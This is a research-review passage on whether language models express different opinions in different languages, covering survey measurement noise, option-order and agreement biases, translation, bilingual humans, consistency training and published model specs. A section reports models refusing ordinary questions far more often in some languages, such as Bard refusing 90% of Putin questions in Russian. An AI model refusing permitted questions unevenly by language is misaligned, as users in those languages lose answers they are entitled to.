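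Results from *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) fit this concern. The average score was −1.10 in English, compared with 1.18 in Amharic and 1.22 in Northern Sotho (spoken in South Africa), which both have relatively little text for models to learn from. But weak language skills are unlikely to explain why Spanish scored −0.03 and Portuguese −2.49. Most of the scores are also imprecise because there were only 62 statements per language, and many of the confidence intervals include zero.

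*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* used 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Researchers asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, in English and in Chinese, to give the arguments on both sides of each statement and then agree or disagree. Most of the models' scores on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions did not differ significantly between the languages. The clearest exceptions were GPT-4.1's and DeepSeek-R1's scores on two dimensions each.

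This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. The researchers used Google Translate without having a Chinese speaker check the translations, and only 24 of the statements concern long-term orientation, one of the six dimensions. Each score also averages over statements on many subjects, so opposite changes on different statements can cancel out.

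## Tests of the measurement: noise, translation and human bilinguals

A model's answers can differ between languages for reasons unrelated to opinion. The model may answer partly at random, favor an option because of its place in the list, or refuse more questions in one language than in another. Researchers have measured several of these effects, and some are as large as the effect of changing the language. In experiments, bilingual people's answers also depend on the language of the interview, so perfect consistency may be too much to expect of a model.

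### How often answers match by chance

Suppose a model says yes to a question 80% of the time, whatever the language. Its view is the same in every language, but a researcher who asks once in each of four languages will often get a mixed result. The four answers match only if all are yes or all are no, and the probability of that is

$$0.8^4+0.2^4\approx 0.41.$$

The model looks inconsistent 59% of the time. The result depends heavily on how firmly it leans toward one answer:

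| Chance of "yes" in every language | Two languages match | Four languages match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 68% | 41% |
| 90% | 82% | 66% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% |

A model whose answers vary little when a question is repeated therefore gets a higher consistency score than one whose answers vary a lot, even if language affects neither. To find out whether language matters, a researcher also has to ask the question four times in English. If those answers also match 41% of the time, changing the language has added no inconsistency.

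Comparing single answers can also hide a real difference. Let *p* be the chance of a yes in English and *q* the chance in Chinese. An English and a Chinese answer disagree more often than two answers in the same language do, on average, and the excess is exactly

$$(p-q)^2.$$

If a chatbot chooses one of two options 80% of the time in one language (*p*) and 70% of the time in another (*q*), two of its answers disagree 38% of the time when they come from different languages and, on average, 37% of the time when they come from the same language. The real difference of ten points is almost impossible to detect unless the researcher asks many times in each language and compares the percentages. Even with 100 answers per language, the standard error of the difference is about six points for a single question. Rystrøm and colleagues compared agreement between languages with agreement within one,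 but many of the other studies have no such baseline.

### When repetition is too easy a test

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness, and asked each Swiss ballot question once per language. Random sampling cannot explain why Mistral Large gave the same answer in all four languages to only half the questions. But every translation changes the wording, and even a trivial change of wording can flip a model's answer if the model leans only slightly one way. The fairer baseline at this setting is how often the answer changes when a question is reworded in the same language.

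In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between languages with a baseline from repeated answers in one language. They wrote 224 short scenarios with two reasonable choices each, half setting obedience against personal freedom and half setting religious against secular values. Eleven models answered all of them in English and in Russian at temperature zero, at least 30 times each. The share of freedom-minded choices changed by 0.029 on average between the languages, and the share of secular choices by 0.036. Splitting the repeated answers in one language into two random halves never produced a gap above 0.0013.

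By that standard, the effect of language is clearly real but small. It is equivalent to a net change on three or four of the 112 scenarios in each half, though more could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. To see whether the shift would hold for other scenarios, the researchers treated each scenario as one observation. Only two of 22 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and neither was after correction for the number of tests. They note that detecting an effect this small would take about 1,000 scenarios. The models ranked in much the same order in both languages, with rank correlations of 0.90 for freedom and 0.79 for secular values.

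This is evidence against large differences between languages, but only for one pair of languages and one set of questions. In an earlier study by the same team, which used Hofstede's dimensions and five languages, a single model's answers often varied more between languages than different models' answers varied within one language.

### Small models, three languages and six countries

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) varied the survey procedure. He gave 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech to four tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM (built for European languages) and Qwen2.5. He made the questions less personal, for example by changing "your life" to "human life", and native speakers corrected the machine translations against the official ones. He had the models either give only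 a number or write out their reasoning first, and he compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, with repeated sampling.

The main measure puts every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, squares the gap between the model's average and the country's, and averages the result over all the questions. Lower is closer. These are the distances between the models' English answers and Americans' answers:

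| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning, greedy | Reasoning, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, Americans are 0.009 from the British, 0.017 from Czechs and 0.046 from Iranians. The largest gap between any two of the study's six countries is 0.069, between Germany and Iran. Depending on how Libovický chose the next token, Mistral's answers were therefore either nearly as close to Americans' answers as Czechs' are, or much further from them than Iranians' are.

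Sampling has an advantage partly because an average over many answers can fall between two points on the scale, as a national average does, while a single answer cannot. Libovický recommends combining reasoning with at least 100 samples, but EuroLLM's figures show that reasoning does not help every model.

He also tested whether a model's answers are closer to a country's when the prompt is in that country's language. The correlations were generally weak. He singles out EuroLLM, with a correlation of up to 0.37, and attributes it to the model's European training data, but his detailed results suggest another cause. With greedy decoding and no reasoning, EuroLLM's distance from Germany was 0.186 in English and 0.300 in German, so prompting in German made the match worse. The model matched better in English, which is the matching language for two of the four Western countries. A correlation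 that pools all the languages can therefore show a benefit from using a country's language even though using German did not help.

The same results show whether answering in a country's language brings a model closer to that country in particular. When Qwen answered in Czech instead of English, with sampling and no reasoning, its distance from Czechia fell from 0.080 to 0.053, but its distance from the United States fell more, from 0.074 to 0.041. EuroLLM's answers in Czech moved away from both Czechs' answers (0.068 to 0.129) and Germans' (0.081 to 0.157). In both cases, the language changed how well the model matched people in general much more than it brought out Czech opinions. On a second measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, Qwen's gain was largest for Czechia, but by a narrow margin. These are small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

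### Answers that fit together differently

All the measures so far score each question separately, but people's answers to different questions are also related. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for each country and across repeated runs for each model. He then measured how much the resulting tables of correlations differed.

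The distance between any two countries was 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral's distance from the United States was 1.62, even in the setup that best matched Americans' average answers. Its answers were more tightly linked than Americans', with an overall correlation strength of 2.80 compared with 1.66. Qwen's reached 3.33 when it gave only numbers. Libovický concludes that the models impose more rigid patterns than people do, although Llama 3's answers were more loosely linked than Americans' when it gave only numbers (0.90).

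Each run was a single conversation that included the model's earlier answers, which may have strengthened the links between answers. But people also remember their earlier answers in an interview. A model can thus come close to a country's averages, in any language, without resembling a sample of its people.

### The order of the options

A more basic problem is that models respond to features of a question that should not matter. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation of the differences between countries in the survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

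That comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because national averages combine many people's answers and so lie close together. A model that moves one step on a four-point scale moves by 0.33, so one such step on about a third of the questions gives an average shift of 0.11. But a shift of that size matters for studies of language, because Wedgwood and colleagues found that changing only the language shifted answers by an average of 0.105 to 0.137. Reversing the options can therefore change a model's answers about as much as translating the question.

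Smaller models can be more sensitive to the direction of the answer scale. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the scale moved the average answers of models built on Phi-3-mini by about 0.20. Such effects are generally modest in surveys of people.

Keeping the options in the same order in every language does not solve the problem, because the pull of a position can itself depend on the language. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used knowledge questions and put the correct answer first, second, third or last every time. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points:

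| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

These questions have correct answers, which should limit how much an answer option's position affects a model's choice. Position could plausibly matter more for opinion questions. If so, GPT-5.2's preferences might seem to change in Chinese mainly because position affects it more in that language. Extended reasoning before the answer nearly removed the position effect in DeepSeek-V3.2, and a researcher can reduce it in any model by averaging over different option orders in each language.

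Option order may explain the Russian results in *GYROval*. The freedom-minded or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios whose options the researchers could classify automatically, and the main test never changed the order. Ten of the eleven models chose the freedom-minded option more often in Russian. They may express slightly different values in Russian, or just be slightly more inclined to pick the second option there. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the team's records do not include the pilot's size or which models it covered.

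### Agreeing, and having to choose

A tendency to agree can cause the same confusion. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 tuned models. Such questionnaires often include statements worded in opposite directions, so people who agree with one kind tend to reject the other. The correlation between the two was −0.69 to −0.82 for people but +0.61 to +0.81 for the models, so models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other too. A model that agrees more readily in one language, as Llama 4 Maverick seemed to do with the Swiss questions in Italian, will seem to change its views on every question worded in the same direction.

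Leaving out a neutral option can also create a preference. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in different countries, following an earlier study in which the model seemed to value some nationalities above others. With four options and no midpoint, it again favored some countries. When they added "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

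The model may have a slight lean that doesn't show when a neutral option is available, and that lean could matter in a task that forces a choice. But the result also makes it more likely that the forced choice caused some of the reversals between languages on disputes between countries.

### How much survives these objections

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure how often such noise exceeds the differences between models. For each of their 12 models and ten cultural-map questions, they added the variation from repeating a prompt to the variation from rewording it, and divided the sum by the spread between models. The noise was larger than the spread in 49 of 117 usable cases, including six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and two for GPT-4o mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of homosexuality under 25 of 29 alternative prompts, though its ratings had a standard deviation of only 1.23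 on a ten-point scale.

Adding the two kinds of variation is strict, because the combined noise is smaller than their sum if they are independent. The test also measures whether one model can be told apart from others, so models that truly agree will fail it even if each is fairly steady. All of the prompts were in English, so the study does not show how the noise compares with the effect of language.

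Country rankings seem more stable than individual answers, since countries kept nearly the same relative positions when Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options. This is consistent with the findings of Khan and colleagues, because a new order can change a model's answers without changing which countries those answers are closest to. "Closer to Americans than to Egyptians" is therefore a safer conclusion than "0.015 closer to Germans when asked in German".

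### Refusals that depend on the language

Models refuse questions more often in some languages than in others. *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias* (2025) tested models on the same sensitive questions in several languages and found the highest refusal rates in Hindi, Chinese and Korean, and particularly low rates in Spanish and German. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites a finding by Urman and Makhortykh that Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian, compared with 19% in English.

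Most studies leave refusals out of the scores, which can make a model's opinions appear to differ between languages when they don't. Suppose a model would agree with 60 of 100 statements in both English and Hindi, but in Hindi it refuses to answer 30 of those 60. Its rate of agreement falls from 60% in English to 43% in Hindi (30 of the 70 it answers). Refusals tend to fall on the most contested subjects, where countries also differ most. In *GYROval*, however, unusable replies made up only 1.8% of the total in English and 2.1% in Russian, too few to affect the scores much.

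### Official and machine translations

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared official and machine translations of a 62-item political questionnaire that produces an economic and a social score. The study tested the models on the English version, the official Spanish and French versions, and new machine translations into both languages.

The shifts between languages were similar with the official and machine translations. Across models, the shifts from English to Spanish under the two translations correlated at 0.94 on the economic score and 0.96 on the social score, and those from English to French correlated above 0.98. A bad official translation therefore does not explain the general pattern. However, these correlations would not detect an error that affected every model equally, such as the machine translation moving each one a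 point further left.

Individual results were less reliable. On the economic score, the difference between Spanish and French for Qwen2.5 was −0.312 with the official versions and 1.062 with the machine translations, which reversed the order of the two languages. The researchers ran the two versions in separate sessions, so some of the change could be chance. A difference of a few tenths of a point for one model, measured with one translation, is weak evidence that the model has different politics in the two languages.

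### Bilingual people

People who choose to be interviewed in Spanish in the United States differ in many ways from those who choose English, so researchers can learn little about the effect of language by comparing the two groups. Instead, they recruit bilingual people and randomly assign the language of each interview.

*Unexpected, but consistent and pre-registered* did this with 1,645 bilingual Latino adults, asking about public health measures against COVID-19. The researchers predicted that interviewing people in Spanish would raise support, because earlier work linked the language to norms of concern for others. Instead, it lowered support.

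Pérez and Tavits (2018), in *Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions*, ran two experiments with bilingual adults and found that interviewing people in a minority language led them to judge politics more in terms of ethnic divisions. They attribute this to the language bringing those divisions to mind. On this account, people draw on different considerations when they answer in each language, rather than holding a separate set of opinions in each.

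Zavala-Rojas, in *Exploring Language Effects in Crosscultural Survey Research*, compared the answers the same bilinguals gave about politics in two languages. She first checked that the questions worked the same way in both, then estimated the correlation between the underlying attitudes, correcting for random error in the answers. The correlation was below one, so the bilinguals' political attitudes in one language did not perfectly match those in the other.

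A model that gave identical answers in every language would therefore be more consistent than these people. Some change between languages does not by itself show that a model lacks coherent views or that its training went wrong. The COVID-19 experiment also weakens the assumption that switching languages should move answers toward what that language's culture is known for, since this did not happen even among people who grew up with the language.

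The comparison with people is limited because similar shifts could have different causes. A bilingual person may associate Spanish with family and English with work, and may adjust an answer to suit the interviewer, whereas a model has learned from text by millions of different writers. The experiments with bilingual people also used their own questions and scales, so we can't tell from their results whether a shift of, say, 0.12 on World Values Survey questions is more than a bilingual person would show. To find out, researchers could randomly assign bilingual people to two official versions of the survey and give a model the same two versions. That would also show how much of the difference between countries in the survey comes from the language of the questionnaire, since respondents in Russia and Vietnam answered in different languages.

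## What people want: one answer everywhere or a local one

A chatbot could give the same answer in every language, or it could answer each user as people in that user's country would. It is not obvious which is better, so the differences between languages found in the studies above may be a fault or a success. There is little direct evidence on what people want. The closest evidence comes from a survey of professionals about medical questions and a large study of which chatbot replies people in five countries prefer.

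### The case for one answer

People who ask the same question have a claim to equal treatment. French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss voters decide on the same laws, so a chatbot that recommends yes to one group and no to the other is hard to justify. Unequal answers about health could do harm. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which GPT-4o and Qwen3, when asked in Chinese rather than English, gave more stigmatizing answers about mental illness and rated depression as less severe.

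Giving the same answer in every language also makes a chatbot more predictable. A developer who has tested it in English has a better idea of what it will tell people in Korean, and a bilingual user can't get a different answer by switching languages.

The most practical argument against matching answers to a language is that a person's language does not reveal their country or opinions. As Bui and colleagues point out, a medical question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Arabic speakers in Morocco, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia live under different laws, and many others live in Europe. Even a correct guess about the country is weak evidence of one person's views. A parent in Cairo who asks for advice about a gay son may be asking because the usual local answer seems wrong. The parent might also get an answer that few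 people in Egypt would give, since changing the language has often moved models' answers away from the speakers' opinions, and naming a country can bring out stereotypes.

### The case for adaptation

If a chatbot is to give the same answer in every language, someone has to choose that answer. Most models' default answers are closest to those of Americans and other rich Western publics, so giving the default in every language would spread those societies' views on subjects such as divorce and religion to everyone else.

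Some questions also have different right answers in different places. Bui and colleagues give the example of osteoporosis. American guidelines combine bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while guidelines in German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 additional variables. They also cite a study of a chatbot that gave Indian women information about sexual and reproductive health. A benchmark built around Western practice marked down some of the chatbot's locally appropriate advice, in one case because the dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

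These examples support adapting to the place more than to the language. An Indian woman needs the Indian advice even if she writes in English. Supporters of adapting to the language can reply that every prompt has a language, but many don't mention the user's country or health system. But a chatbot can ask where the user lives, or state which country's guidelines it is following.

Opinions are a harder case than medical guidelines. A German guideline is relevant to a German patient because German doctors follow it. If most people in a country disapprove of divorce, that does not by itself make disapproval the right answer for someone who lives there. The right answer depends partly on whether moral standards themselves differ between societies, which survey data cannot settle.

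### Describing the range of views

A chatbot can also decline to take a side and describe what people on each side think. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that as many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that the same percentage should agree on both sides. If one answer satisfies 80% of one side and 40% of the other, and a second satisfies 60% of both, the second is the neutral one.

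The choice of language or country still matters. The sides in the abortion debate differ between Sweden and Nigeria, so an answer that both sides accept in one country may seem one-sided in the other. *Clash of Languages* found that models' attempts at neutral text also lean differently in different languages.

Surveys work poorly on a chatbot of this kind, because it has no answer to whether divorce is justifiable on a scale from 1 to 10. If researchers leave out its refusals, its scores are based on the less contested questions. If they count refusals as the midpoint, it will seem to resemble countries whose averages are near the middle. If they force a choice, they measure an answer that its users would rarely see. A better test would record which views its replies include in each language and ask people who hold those views whether the replies describe them fairly.

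### What medical professionals said

Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States who worked in medicine, anthropology or natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language models. They asked about medical answers, such as a diagnosis or a recommended therapy, not about opinions. Respondents chose between two positions. The first was that answers should rest only on current scientific knowledge, regardless of the question's language. The second was that answers should follow the medical practices of the language's culture, because language is part of cultural identity.

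Among the medical respondents, 57% of Americans favored adaptation, compared with 47% of Spaniards and 35% of Germans. The American majority was about 30 people to 23, which could easily be chance, but the gap between the Americans and the Germans was statistically significant. NLP respondents were also divided. Only the anthropologists had a clear preference in all three countries, with at least 75% favoring adaptation in each.

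The second position combines the claims that an answer should suit the patient's culture and that the language of the question shows which culture that is. A doctor who accepted only the first claim had no good option to choose. In eight of the 44 relevant written comments, respondents pointed out that language and culture are different. The most common theme, in 13 comments, was that the medical content should stay the same while how it is communicated may vary. On that view, a reply could be warmer in Hindi than in English as long as the advice was the same.

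The survey respondents were professionals, not patients, and all came from Western countries. Bui and colleagues found no research on whether consistent or adapted answers lead to better results for patients.

They then put the same question to 11 open models, telling each one to answer as a member of one of the professions in one of the three countries. These are the percentages who chose consistency:

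| Profession | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropology | 19% | 16% |
| NLP | 61% | 80% |
| Medicine | 54% | 84% |

The models greatly overestimated support for consistency in two of the three professions, and they did not reproduce the difference between American and German medical respondents. A developer who used them instead of a survey would conclude that doctors largely agreed on the question.

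When the prompt named no profession or country, some models' answers to this question depended on the language. Aya Expanse 32B favored adaptation in all 20 attempts in English and all 20 in German, but consistency in all 20 in Spanish. Three other models chose consistency every time in all three languages.

### Which replies people prefer

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied which everyday chatbot replies people prefer. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose one of four replies in a local language. The researchers prepared three of the replies, one for each end of a value scale and one balanced. The fourth was the default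 reply of Llama 3.3 70B. As an example of how preferences might differ, the researchers suggest that some people struggling with a loss would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one.

The main analysis used the two scales of the Inglehart-Welzel map. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell in each quarter of the map. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of their scores were in the quarter for secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of the human scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales. This count is generous because it includes people who lean much further in that direction than any model does.

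Part of the spread among people is probably noise, because each person made only about seven choices per scale (assuming the requests were split evenly between the two scales), while each model answered every request. But noise would not put the models so far to one side of the average person. The results also don't show that people like neutral replies, because someone who always picks the balanced reply gets the same middle score as someone who alternates between the two ends.

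Zhang and colleagues did not ask whether a reply should depend on the language, but their results suggest that a single default would suit many people badly, whether it was for the whole world or just for France or India, because people within each country want such different things. The models did vary somewhat by language, leaning less strongly toward secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some moved toward traditional and survival values. Even if that move suited the average Indian participant better, it would suit many other Indians worse.

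Because models give such similar replies, it is also hard to train them on people's actual preferences. In preference tuning, raters can only choose among the replies they see. When the researchers sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30%. Asking the model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. Developers can use it to train models on a wider range of preferences.

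### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers who want one answer in every language can train for it. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* introduces a method called direct consistency optimization, which combines a model's answers in two languages. Let *ρ* be the original model, *x* a question, *y* a possible answer, and *x′* and *y′* their translations. If the translations are perfect, the trained model's target is

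$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\rho(y\mid x)\,\rho(y'\mid x')^{\beta}.$$

The method multiplies each answer's probability in one language by its probability in the other, then rescales the results to add up to one. Each language has its own β, which sets how much the other language counts. The two β values multiply to one, so increasing the influence of English on the Swahili answers reduces the influence of Swahili on the English ones.

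The experiments used questions with correct answers, but an invented opinion question shows what the same formula would do to a model's views. These are the percentages for "agree":

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 30 |
| Both languages count equally | 63 | 63 |
| English counts for more (β of 0.1 in English, 10 in Swahili) | 79 | over 99.9 |

With equal weights, the model produces a compromise. The researchers also tried the weights in the last row, which hardly change the English answer but reverse the Swahili one. The method counts this result as consistent because both languages now favor the same answer, although the preference is much stronger in one than in the other.

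Giving English more weight makes sense for factual questions because the models were more accurate in English. Doing so raised accuracy in Swahili by 4.2 percentage points without lowering it in English, and changed 54% of the Swahili answers and 19% of the English ones. Combining languages also helps because a model's correct answers tend to have higher confidence, so the language with the correct answer usually has more influence. Neither reason applies to opinions, because a view given with high confidence in English is no more likely to be right for a Swahili speaker.

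The researchers warn that enforcing consistency too strictly "risks erasing legitimate language-specific and culture-specific variation", and ask future researchers to distinguish such variation from error. This could be difficult even for a developer who trains only on facts. When the researchers trained a model on 390 microeconomics questions, its consistency also rose by about 11 points in subjects as distant as anatomy and college mathematics. It is unknown whether the effect would extend to opinion questions.

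### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI revised it in October 2026 and wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version includes a default on following relevant social norms. If "relevant" means the norms of the user's country, models could adapt their answers to that country.

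Other parts of the revision discourage guessing a user's opinions from their language. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It also reports that models should use context without overgeneralizing from it and ask for clarification when needed. A model that followed this advice might ask an Arabic speaker which country a legal question concerns, but would not assume that the user shares that country's majority view on divorce.

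On contested questions, OpenAI has favored neutrality. Its 2025 guidelines included the default "Assume an objective point of view", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encouraged answering politically or culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also let users and developers override many of its defaults because, it said, no default works for everyone. Users and developers can therefore request a locally adapted answer, so the model doesn't have to infer from the language that they want one.

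Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, relies more on judgment. In the version online in May 2026, Askell and Carlsmith write that the company generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. They accept that this makes Claude less predictable, which is a drawback for anyone who wants the same answer in every language. They say that "good values" means care and practical wisdom, not a fixed set of correct values.

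Under the constitution, Claude should also show "professional reticence" about its personal opinions. The blogger Szczesny quotes this passage and lists the standard, which he says is borrowed from the behavior of senior employees, among the document's cultural assumptions. He doubts that all of those assumptions are useful outside the United States.
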